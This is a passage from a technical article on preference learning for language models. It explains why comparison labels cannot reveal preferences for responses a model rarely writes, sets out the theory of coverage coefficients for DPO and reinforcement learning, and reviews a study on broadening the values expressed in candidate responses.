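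In a second experiment, they removed the overlap altogether. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and added synthetic labels for the missing combinations. A reward model trained with each standard applied only to its own kind of prompt did well on new prompts of that kind. When the standards were swapped, its accuracy fell to just under 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Three model designs failed in this way, and all improved when the training data mixed the standards across both kinds of prompt. Here the missing combinations involved prompts rather than a style of response, but the logic is the same as for the emails.

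### What training would have to do

Even if training had the right reward, it could make a very rare kind of email common only if that kind had a large enough reward advantage. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of one email against another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Raising playful emails from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 means multiplying their odds by 99,999. The natural logarithm of 99,999 is about 11.5, so playful emails need a reward advantage of about $11.5\,\beta$ over the rest.

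Whether that is a lot depends on the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the advantage has to be 11.5, nearly three times what playfulness is worth to this user. With $\beta = 0.1$, it only has to be 1.15, a gap at which a user would choose the playful email over the plain one just 76% of the time. A fairly mild preference can therefore overcome extreme rarity if the penalty is weak and the reward is right.

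However, the reward learned from plain pairs is wrong. If training leaves $w_f$ at zero, a playful email gets the same reward as an equally clear plain one. Their relative odds are then multiplied by $e^0 = 1$, so they stay where the reference model put them, however weak the penalty is. The model learns to write clearer emails, but not funnier ones.

Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, argue that DPO can shift a large share of probability onto responses that never appear as preferred in the training data. But nothing in the labels makes this probability more likely to go to playful emails than to gibberish. They also describe how high average accuracy can hide errors in the model's reward estimates. If most of the data compares the same two responses, the model may estimate the rewards of both accurately and get only a third, rarely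 compared response wrong.

### Four reasons a label may not help

A developer who sees no improvement after collecting hundreds of labels could be facing any of four problems, and the remedies differ.

**The wanted feature never varies.** This is the cancellation described above. More labels or more careful annotators won't help, because nobody is making a mistake. The candidates have to differ in that feature.

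**The feature varies, but rarely.** More labels would eventually reveal the user's preference, but the number needed would be impractical, and changing how the model generates candidates is usually much easier. Someone who has looked at 500 plain pairs can't tell whether playful emails are rare or absent, but the distinction makes little difference in practice.

**The two candidates are close to a tie.** The labels are then noisy, which is the most common complaint about preference data. Nath and colleagues found that about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback have equal scores. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to compare 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each, then sorted the pairs by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4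 agreed with the original labels 83% of the time and gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half the pairs. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time on fewer than 40%. The researchers also showed that discarding the small-gap pairs produced better reward models, even though it left less data.

This seems to contradict the advice of Shen and colleagues, who want uncertain outcomes. Part of the explanation is that there are two kinds of near tie. Two emails can tie because they are almost identical, and the information formula squares their small difference, so comparing them gives almost no information. A crisp plain email can also tie with a rambling funny one, and that comparison is very informative because it shows how much clarity the user would give up for a joke. Both pairs have a small reward gap, so filtering by reward gap discards both.

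The rest of the answer probably lies with the annotators. The information formula assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the HH-RLHF labels come from people, and most datasets have only one label per pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues calculate that estimating a pair's win rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 97 repeated labels if the pair is evenly matched, and 35 if it splits 90 to 10. Neither approach helps the user who wants playful emails, since both choose among pairs that already exist.

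**The label is clear, but the user hardly cares about the difference.** If a user picks an email that begins "Dear all" over one that begins "Dear Sir or Madam" 95% of the time, the reward gap between them is about 3. That gap is measured relative to the randomness in the user's own choices. It is large by that standard, but it might still be trivial compared with something the pairs never tested. If playfulness were worth 30 to the user, the greeting would matter little by comparison. A dataset full of such pairs would have consistent labels, and a reward model trained on it would score very well, so this is the easiest of the four problems to overlook.

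*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry rewards are determined (up to a constant) only because the model fixes the amount of noise in advance. If the noise can differ between responses and the model also has to learn it, multiplying all the rewards and all the noise by the same factor leaves every label probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the unit of reward. The paper solves this by adding judgements of whether individual responses clear each of two set levels of quality. This recovers both the reward and the noise, but only for the kinds of responses in the dataset.

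### What one demonstration adds

Now suppose the user writes an email. It scores 1 for playfulness and 0.6 for clarity, because the jokes make it a little less clear. Its advantage in reward over email A is $w_f - 0.2\,w_c$. If the user prefers it, $w_f$ must be greater than $0.2\,w_c$, which is 0.4. This one comparison shows that $w_f$ is positive, while 500 million plain pairs gave no information about it.

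When a user prefers a playful email to a plain one, that comparison reveals almost nothing about the size of $w_f$, the weight on playfulness. Weights of 0.5, 4 and 400 all fit. Raising $w_f$ always makes the observed preference more probable, so fitting a reward model to this comparison alone would push the weight up without limit. More comparisons between playful and plain emails won't help much, because the user will prefer the playful one in nearly all of them. Measuring the size requires pairs in which the more playful email sometimes loses, for instance because it is much less clear than the other. The size determines how much clarity the model should give up for a joke, and whether the reward advantage of playful emails exceeds the $11.5\,\beta$ needed to make them common.

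Even the sign of the user's taste for playfulness is settled only if the preference for the demonstration is certain. If it were an ordinary noisy label, the user who loves playfulness would pick the demonstration over A 97% of the time, the indifferent user 40% of the time, and the user who hates jokes 1% of the time. Seeing the demonstration win once would then favor loving playfulness over hating jokes by about 80 to 1, but over indifference by only about 2.4 to 1. DITTO avoids this problem by assuming that the user's own text always wins.

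Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons can determine a reward more precisely than perfect ones. If mistakes become more common as the reward gap shrinks, as in the Bradley-Terry model, then the mistake rate shows how large the gap is. A judge who never made a mistake would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues add that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

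A demonstration also contains more than a single comparison. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

$$P(y \mid \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\,k\,r^*(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\,k\,r^*(y')}}$$

The number $k$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two options and $k = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If every option is equally playful, the playfulness term is a common factor in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. The argument about pairs therefore also holds for rankings of ten or a hundred emails.

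A person giving a demonstration chooses from the set of everything they could have done. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room, where the person may care about reaching a goal, staying off a rug and keeping the rug clean. Comparing two paths that both end at the goal gives no evidence of whether the person wants the robot to get there, but a demonstrated path does, because the person could have drawn one that stopped short. Similarly, a user who writes a playful email has chosen it over all the plain ones they could have written, including those the reference model would have offered.

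But nobody observes this set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about it can make the inferred reward worse. If participants in DITTO's user study left one of GPT-4's courteous sentences in a demonstration, they may have liked it, or they may not have bothered to change it. Treating the demonstration as a free choice from all possible emails would mean inferring a preference for the sentence in either case. Jeon and colleagues also describe a more cautious option, which is to treat an edit as a comparison between only the original and the improved version.

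### What "irrelevant" can strictly mean

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions indistinguishable if they would generate the same data, even in unlimited amounts. The users with playfulness weights of 4, 0 and −4 have indistinguishable rewards as long as they see only plain emails. Skalse and colleagues use "masking" for changes to a reward that affect only cases that never appear in the data.

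Being unable to tell rewards apart is sometimes harmless. Labels can't reveal a constant added to every reward, but the constant doesn't change the ideal policy. The missing playfulness weight can be harmless too. Suppose a system drafts ten emails with the reference model and sends the one with the highest learned reward. If all ten are plain, all three users would want the same draft sent, and labels on plain pairs are the right data for choosing it. The weight starts to matter once the model can write playfully, because the three users then want very different things. Skalse and colleagues point out that no guarantee is possible when a reward learned in one setting is used in another with little overlap, and that the outcome then depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm.

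Shaikh and colleagues' phrase "essentially irrelevant" is therefore correct in a narrow sense. Labels on equally unplayful emails carry no information about how much the user values playfulness, though they do carry information about clarity and anything else that differs between the candidates. If the annotator cared about seeing the time and place in the first line, the model could have learned that from the 500 labels in the ice cream test without its emails getting noticeably closer to "some EYE SCREAM".

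The two-feature example may overstate how much we can learn from the labels, because it assumes that clarity is worth the same in every email. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that features seldom combine so simply. Their example is conciseness, whose best level differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing. If the user wants plain emails to be direct but playful ones to take longer to reach the point, the reward has an extra term that depends on clarity and playfulness together and is zero for every plain email. The labels would then give an accurate clarity weight for plain emails, which the user doesn't want, but the wrong weight for the playful emails they do want.

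## What does theory prove about missing coverage?

The user who wants playful emails is a made-up example. Theorists have studied the general case, asking how many labels or samples from the model any learner needs when the model rarely writes the best responses. Their answers depend on a number called the coverage coefficient.

### Coverage as a ratio

Take a target policy $\pi$, divide the probability it gives each response by the probability the sampling model gives it, and keep the largest ratio:

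$$C(\pi) = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A coefficient of 1 means the two models are identical, and a large coefficient means poor coverage. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) informally describes the coefficient as the number of responses one must draw from the reference model to get a high-reward one by chance.

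The table shows this calculation for the user who gives clarity a weight of 2 and playfulness a weight of 4. Each kind of email counts as a single response, and the target is the ideal policy with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.5.

| Email | Reference model | Reward | Ideal policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and clear | 60% | 1.6 | 30.1% | 0.50 |
| Plain and muddled | 39.9% | 0.6 | 2.7% | 0.07 |
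| Playful | 0.1% | 5.2 | 67.2% | 672 |

The coefficient is 672, which is close to the 1,000 draws it takes on average to see one playful email.

The choice of target matters a great deal. The next table compares two targets as playful emails become rarer: the ideal policy, which is penalized for departing from the reference model, and the user's own writing, which is always playful.

| How often the reference model is playful | How often the ideal policy is playful | Coefficient for the ideal policy | Coefficient for the user's own writing |
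|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 672 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 2,007 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02% | 2,047 | 10 million |
| Never | 0% | 1.5 | infinite |

The coefficient for the user's own writing grows without limit. The coefficient for the ideal policy levels off, because the penalty stops that policy from raising any response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the range of the rewards. In the last row it falls almost to 1, because the ideal policy no longer contains any playful emails and the reference model covers it nearly perfectly. Most of the theorems below measure success against the ideal policy, so their coefficient can be good even when the user never gets what they want.

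### Why DPO needs more coverage than reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues use coverage to explain why reinforcement learning with a separate reward model often beats DPO on the same comparisons. *Global coverage* requires the ratio to stay below a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every possible policy. *Local coverage* requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

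Global coverage is very demanding because it applies to every possible policy, including one that always writes the same response. That policy's ratio is one divided by the reference model's probability for the response, which is about $10^{60}$ for the 200-token email at a probability of 0.5 per token. Since the reference model's probability is rarely exactly zero, global coverage usually holds formally, but with a constant too large to be useful.

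The theorem for DPO assumes that the reward implicit in the trained policy has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses. The DPO policy then falls short of the ideal policy by at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The proof first bounds the shortfall by the reward errors on responses that the ideal policy and the DPO policy would generate. The assumption doesn't bound these errors directly, because it covers only the reference model's responses. But a response can be at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as common under either policy as under the reference model, so its error can count at most that many times as much. The condition has to be global because DPO doesn't restrict which policy training produces.

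Song and colleagues also prove that the guarantee fails without global coverage. In their counterexample with three responses, the reference model writes $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by a small amount $\delta$ for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. The policy then gives each of them $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times its ideal probability. The ideal probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ add up to one, so the new ones add up to less than one, and the remainder goes to $y_3$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, 39% of the policy's output would be $y_3$, a response that no one ever compared with anything. The reference model never writes $y_3$, so the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's score on the training objective is minus infinity.

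More labels can't fix this, because a comparison of $y_1$ with $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their implicit rewards. That difference is already exactly right, since both rewards are off by the same amount. The DPO loss is the same whether the policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 0%, 39% or 99%.

This is an existence proof. It shows that some policy can meet the accuracy condition and still fail, but not that training will find that policy. To see what training does, Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 500 unrelated responses, whose rewards they drew at random between −10 and 10. They generated 10,000 labelled pairs from the first 250 responses only. As DPO trained on these pairs, the average probability of the other 250 responses rose, although the data contained no information about whether they were any good. (The outcome can be better when responses share features.)

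Reinforcement learning avoids this failure if the learned reward is bounded, which developers usually ensure by clipping or normalizing it. Suppose the reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}/Z$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward. The logarithm of that factor is $\hat r/\beta - \log Z$. Its first part is at most $R'/\beta$, and $\log Z$ is at least $-R'/\beta$, so:

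$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The policy can't leave this neighbourhood, so local coverage is enough. The shortfall is at most a constant times $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{local}}$ is the largest ratio among policies in the neighbourhood. In the three-response example, the probability of $y_3$ starts at zero and stays there.

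This second guarantee compares the trained policy with the best policy under the KL penalty, which stays near the reference model. Meeting the guarantee therefore does not ensure the behaviour the user wants. If the reference model never writes playfully, reinforcement learning can match that best policy exactly and still never produce a playful email, because the bound that keeps the policy from writing gibberish also keeps it from writing jokes.

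Even within the neighbourhood, coverage can be poor. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20. By a formula from Song and colleagues, a policy within that limit could write a particular response half the time even though the reference model writes it about $10^{17}$ times less often. They therefore have to assume that $C_{\text{local}}$ is reasonably small. A weaker assumption is that the reference model covers just the ideal policy. Earlier work proved that this is enough for a method that assumes the worst about poorly covered responses, but that method requires too much computation for language models. Song and colleagues conjecture that the weaker assumption is not enough for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

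Song and colleagues tested part of their explanation by adding the control that DPO lacks. Their variant, HyPO, samples new responses from the model during training and uses them, without labels, to penalize KL divergence. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning, and the researchers accept that coverage may not explain the whole difference.

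### Fixed candidates and fresh ones

So far the candidates have come from one fixed model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes when each new batch of pairs comes from the latest version of the model.

Kim and colleagues describe each response by a list of $d$ known features, such as clarity and playfulness, and assume that the target policy is the reference model reweighted by some combination of them. For each combination of features, they divide its variance among the target's responses by its variance among the sampler's. Their coverage coefficient is the largest of these ratios. This fits the earlier argument that a feature can't affect the labels if it doesn't vary between candidates. In the first table above, playfulness has a variance of about 0.001 under the reference model and 0.22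 under the ideal policy, a ratio of about 220. Kim and colleagues show that their coefficient never exceeds the ratio of probabilities, and it may be much smaller.

Their first main result is a lower bound for learners that see only pairs from the initial model. Ignoring constants and the number of features, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ in the target policy's parameters takes

$$n_{\text{fixed}} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

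labelled pairs. Statistical error normally shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which explains the $\varepsilon^2$. Poor coverage multiplies the cost because, in the worst case, only about one pair in $C$ tells the learner anything about the responses that matter. The bound applies to DPO, to reward models and to any method that someone might invent later, as long as it uses nothing but labels on those pairs. If a different model wrote the candidates, that model's coverage takes the place of $C$.

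The second result concerns on-policy DPO. In each round the current model writes a batch of pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch, with the original reference model still as the baseline. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy in round $k$ and the target, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$. Kim and colleagues prove that after a batch of $n$ pairs, with high probability,

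$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A policy closer to the target covers it better, so its next batch is more informative and brings it closer still. The effect can be dramatic, since $C(r)$ can be as large as $e^{2r}$. At a distance of 10 that is about 485 million, while at a distance of 1 it is only 7.4. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, which gives a total of

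$$n_{\text{fresh}} \;\approx\; \max\!\left(C \,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon},\;\; \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where $R$ is the largest distance from the reference model at which the target might lie. When coverage is poor, the first term dominates, and the cost is coverage times a logarithm of one over the error instead of coverage over squared error.

The next table compares the two for an error of 0.01 and $R = 10$, which corresponds to a penalty weight of about 0.1.

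| Coverage coefficient | Pairs needed, all from the initial model | Pairs needed, redrawn each round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 1 million |
| 1 million | 10 billion | 7 million |
| 100 million | 1 trillion | 700 million |

At this accuracy, redrawing cuts the number of labels by a factor of over 1,000 when coverage is poor, but brings no gain when coverage is good. These figures show only how the number of labels grows, and the constants they leave out are large. The bound on $r_{k+1}^2$ contains a factor of more than 2,800 even before including the number of features.

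For a single user, the most important part of the theorem is its condition on batch size. Every batch must exceed a threshold of roughly $C$, including the first, which comes from the unmodified reference model. If $C$ is 1 million, someone has to label about a million pairs before the theorem guarantees any speed-up. Below the threshold, on-policy sampling may never start to help. It can make good use of a weak signal, but the initial model has to supply that signal. If the first 500 pairs contain no playful email, the second batch will probably be as plain as the first.

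Kim and colleagues also found two ways to reduce the number of labels needed. If coverage improves fast enough as the policy approaches the target, the middle batches can be smaller, because labels are most useful at the beginning and end. The second method is a bigger change. It draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to spread the candidates across all the features. The number of labels needed then no longer depends on coverage, and two rounds are enough. But the designed distribution may include responses that the model would almost never write, and computing it requires solving a separate problem for every prompt.

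### Why fresh sampling may never find the best response

Two earlier papers prove something narrower than the claim Kim and colleagues cite them for, which is that any learner, online or offline, needs a number of samples roughly equal to the coverage coefficient to get started. The difference affects what a developer could do about missing coverage.

One of them is by Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. They consider a prompt with only two possible responses and a reference model that rarely gives the better one. Online DPO samples a new pair from the current model in each round. Xie and colleagues prove that for some such reference model, with a probability that doesn't shrink as $\beta$ does, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable score for as many as

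$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. The reason is simple: the better response may never come up, so no one ever labels it.

How bad this is depends on the penalty. The formula gives only 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$, about 134,000 at 0.01, and about 36 billion at 0.005. Kim and colleagues put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1, and the proof doesn't apply above 0.087. A smaller penalty makes the task harder because the ideal policy then favours even very rare responses, so the learner has to find them.

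The proof covers online DPO, offline DPO, and a version that works in larger batches. Xie and colleagues call all of these passive because they sample whatever the current model produces. Their own algorithm, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that pushes probability away from responses the reference model has already written, which encourages the model to try others. They prove that the number of labels XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover all the policies under consideration, not on how well the reference model covers the target. With two possible responses, a fair coin is such a distribution, and its coverage coefficient is at most 2. However, the added term makes the loss non-convex, and no one has shown that training can minimize it in a reasonable time.

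Foster and colleagues explain why that difficulty is hard to avoid. Their bound is on the number of responses an algorithm must draw from the model, not the number of labels it needs. In their worst case, the reference model almost never writes one hidden response that has a high reward. An algorithm can try reweightings of the model until one happens to favour the hidden response, which takes a number of tries exponential in the number of features. It can also keep sampling from the reference model until the response appears, which takes about $C$ draws. When there are enough features, the minimum number of draws is therefore roughly the smaller of $C$ and $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. The only exception is an algorithm that asks for feedback on at least an eighth of all possible responses.

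Labels can be much cheaper. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws a large number of pairs from the reference model but asks for feedback only when the two responses differ in a feature direction that earlier pairs haven't already covered. The number of labels then depends on the number of features and the desired accuracy, while coverage affects only the computation. (The feedback in their analysis is a numerical score for each response, but they note that the algorithm extends to comparisons.)

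This would help the user who wants playful emails from a model that writes one in 100,000. Instead of labelling about 150,000 pairs to be likely to see a playful one, the user would see only the few pairs that differ in some new way. Software would still have to generate about 300,000 emails, and it would have to recognize playfulness as a new direction. The method stops being feasible when the wanted behaviour is so rare that no practical number of samples would contain it.

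Foster and colleagues also partly address that case. Over a long response, small differences between the two policies' token probabilities multiply. If the ideal policy makes each of 200 tokens twice as probable as the reference model does, the coefficient is about $10^{60}$ for the whole response but only 2 at any one token. They prove that when an algorithm explores piece by piece, the work required can depend on the token-level coefficient instead of the whole-response one. The proof also assumes that the ideal policy has a convenient token-by-token form.

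### Choosing labels when the pool is fixed

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) studies the case where the candidates already exist and the only choice left is which ones to label. Its agents learn tasks such as finding a way through a maze. The paper's bound on the learned policy's shortfall has two parts. One depends only on the pool of recorded actions. The other depends on uncertainty about the reward, and it is the only part that labels can shrink.

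If the pool covers what the best policy does, choosing labels carefully reduces the number needed. In a small artificial environment with 48 states and 4,096 recorded transitions, their method needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the performance possible with every reward known, while random selection needed 132. But their guarantee requires a finite coverage constant, so the pool must contain every feature direction that the best policy uses. They observe that no strategy for choosing labels can recover a missing direction.

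The observation is a remark attached to a definition, not a numbered theorem, and it concerns numerical reward labels. It also applies to comparisons under the same linear rewards. Even if a user gave every plain email in the pool an exact score, the weight on playfulness would remain unknown. Anyone with those scores could simulate any number of comparison labels, so comparisons can't contain more information than the scores do.

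### What the theorems assume

Kim, Foster, Zhang and their colleagues all assume a fixed list of features that the learner can observe in each response. Foster and colleagues defend this as a description of a language model in which training changes only the last layer, and cite some evidence that preference training behaves roughly like this. The assumption makes the learner's task easier. If the list leaves out playfulness, SpannerSampling cannot detect that a playful email is different, and the designed batches of Kim and colleagues would include one only by chance. The assumption also allows labels on plain emails to be informative about playful ones, if the two share enough features.

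The comparison results also rely on the Bradley-Terry model. Kim and colleagues further assume that the judge's labels follow the user's true reward exactly. If the labels follow another reward, as they might when a model does the labelling, on-policy training converges to the judge's preferences instead of the user's.

The target must also be *realisable*, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces it exactly. Kim and colleagues note that if it is not realisable, their results still hold with an extra error term.

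Coverage is still needed when several of these assumptions are relaxed. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, assume neither a feature list nor the Bradley-Terry model. In their setting, a model generates several candidates, labels mark which ones are acceptable, and the learner has to pick an acceptable candidate for a new prompt. They characterize exactly which families of reward functions can be learned this way, but they assume that the reference model generates an acceptable response with probability at least $\gamma$ on almost every prompt. For a 95% chance of including an acceptable response, the model must generate about $3/\gamma$ candidates, which is 3,000 if one in 1,000 responses is acceptable and 300,000 if one in 100,000 is.

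The lower bounds also describe worst cases. Kim and colleagues use responses that share no features, Xie and colleagues choose an unhelpful reference model, and Foster and colleagues use a single hidden response. Each proof shows that a hard case exists, but a particular user and model may not fall into it. No one can compute the coefficient for a real user either, because the target policy depends on the user's true reward, which no one observes. A developer can only estimate how often the model writes something the user would want.

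## How often do models leave out what people want?

The largest attempt to measure this is *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Meta. The team asked 15,000 people which of several chatbot responses they preferred, then checked how often 21 language models write each kind. The study tests the mechanism on broad values, whereas the ice cream example concerns one person's style in emails.

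### What people chose and what the models wrote

The survey company YouGov recruited a representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom". Every prompt came with four short responses from Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default response. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for responses reflecting different values, then picked one from each end of a value scale and one balanced response.

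For 70% of the prompts, they used one of two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, acceptance of social change). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, environmental protection, a say in decisions). Choosing the response at the traditional or survival end scored 0, choosing the balanced response scored 0.5, and choosing the response at the other end scored 1. A participant's position on each scale was their average score.

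The 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then answered each of the same prompts 20 times. GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced response. On responses whose values the researchers had labelled by hand, it was right 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the scale.

People in every country varied widely on both scales, but nearly all the models' scores in English were secular and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' scores match only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The 41% therefore includes people more secular than any of the models, and it doesn't measure how often a model gives people what they want.

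Another weakness of the figure is that the main analysis leaves out every case where a participant chose the default Llama response. This happened 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. If the two scales share their prompts evenly, an American participant's position on each scale is based on about three choices. Someone picking at random among the three curated responses would typically land about 0.25 away from the middle, so some of the spread between people is probably due to chance.

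The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave those ends of the scales two of the four entries. When they put the excluded choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in each country still leaned towards survival values, and the traditional-secular scale stayed balanced. Even so, people in the US chose one of the three alternatives over the default only 39% of the time, compared with 65% in India. Some of the chosen alternatives were responses that a model could easily have written by default.

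The researchers also took a measurement closer to coverage. They drew four responses to a prompt, the most that annotators usually see, and checked whether the set contained at least one response of a given kind. Averaged over the models, 15% of sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained one expressing survival values. (In the paper's text, the researchers report that such responses were missing in 60 to 80% of cases, but these averages imply 85% and 70%.) If the odds were the same for every prompt, about 4% of single responses would be traditional and 8.5% would express survival values. Both kinds would be rare, but far more common than the playful emails, which were one in 100,000.

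Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, did not reliably widen the range of values. For example, GPT-4o replied four times at temperature 1 to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four replies began "Of course!" and asked what was on the person's mind, and one also offered help with the task. The attitude to procrastination hardly changed, even though the wording did.

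### Training on the same prompts with different candidates

A few percent might still be enough to learn from, so the researchers ran a training experiment. They took 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM and built three datasets that differed in where the four candidates came from:

- Llama 3.3 70B wrote four responses independently.
- PRISM's original responses came independently from 21 older models.
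- Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four in a single reply, following the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and a line about formatting.

Zhang and colleagues call the third method *negatively-correlated sampling*, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set. Write $x$ for the user's prompt and $x'$ for that prompt with the instruction added. The probabilities of a set of four are then:

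$$\text{independent: } \prod_{i=1}^{4} \pi(y_i \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{together: } \prod_{i=1}^{4} \pi(y_i \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

When a model samples four responses independently, the fourth is as likely to be secular as the first. When it generates them in sequence, it writes the fourth with three secular responses and a request for diversity already in its context. On the survey prompts, generating in sequence raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction names neither. About 40% of the sets still had no response expressing traditional values, and nearly half had none expressing survival values.

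The researchers replaced PRISM's human choices with those of a GPT-4o judge, which always picked the response closest to one target value, so each dataset simulates a user who cares only about that value. They applied four methods to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters: putting ten chosen responses in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several freshly generated responses against their average. DPO and GRPO both started from the fine-tuned model. The same judge then compared each resulting model with the original on 608 new prompts.

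The table shows DPO's win rates in percent, with the smaller model first. A model that had learned nothing would score about 50.

| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49 / 50 | 56 / 53 | 81 / 82 |
| Secular-rational | 53 / 51 | 53 / 52 | 70 / 64 |
| Survival | 51 / 58 | 62 / 60 | 81 / 85 |
| Self-expression | 68 / 59 | 63 / 62 | 96 / 87 |

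For methods that change the model's weights, win rates ranged from 43 to 68% with independent candidates. With negatively-correlated candidates, 16 of the 24 runs had win rates between 70 and 90%. Gains were smallest for secular-rational values, probably because the original models were already so secular that they had little room to become more so. When the prompt-based method is included, negatively-correlated candidates beat both alternatives in 31 of 32 combinations. Giving one model a one-sentence instruction raised win rates more than drawing candidates from 20 additional models.

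The improvement extended to self-expression and secular-rational values, even though models express those by default. When all four candidates are equally secular, the value cancels out, as playfulness did between plain emails, and the labels become arbitrary because the researchers broke ties at random. So few sets in the independent datasets contained the relevant contrast, and the rest added noise. Rerunning the experiment without the tied pairs would show how much of the failure came from each problem.

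Differences in GRPO's KL penalty could exaggerate the gap. The researchers had to tune the penalty separately for each run. With independent candidates, a weak penalty often produced models that refused everything or answered only "no", so most of those runs used a stronger one, which kept the model closer to where it started. But in four cases the two datasets from a single model used the same penalty, and negatively correlated candidates still did better by 6 to 32 points. DPO's penalty depended on the model and the target value, not on the dataset, so the table above largely avoids this problem.

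Using one model as both labeller and evaluator is only a limited flaw, because the experiment tests whether training can recover the judge's preferences, and the judge is equally fallible on all three datasets. It agreed with 86% of hand labels on the traditional-secular scale and 78% on the other. However, the third dataset may have been easier for the judge. Some responses written together begin by stating their viewpoint, as in "As someone who values productivity". A model can learn to copy such openings, and a judge can spot them easily. When the researchers later used the method to collect human preferences, they told the model to leave these phrases out. The win rates also measure only the target value, not the quality of the answers.

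### Able to write it, but not by default

The study's main lesson is that a response can be missing from the candidates even when the model can write it. For the survey, Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the traditional and survival responses that people chose. Switching language can also elicit such responses. Some models that leaned secular and self-expressive in English moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia's importance, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English but stressed free access and saving time in Hindi.

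Coverage therefore depends on both the model and its prompt. A response may have a tiny probability given $x$ but a substantial one given $x'$. This fits the finding by Cho and colleagues that a model could imitate particular authors once its prompt contained the right material. Failing to learn from one set of candidates is thus weak evidence about what the same model could contribute with a different prompt.

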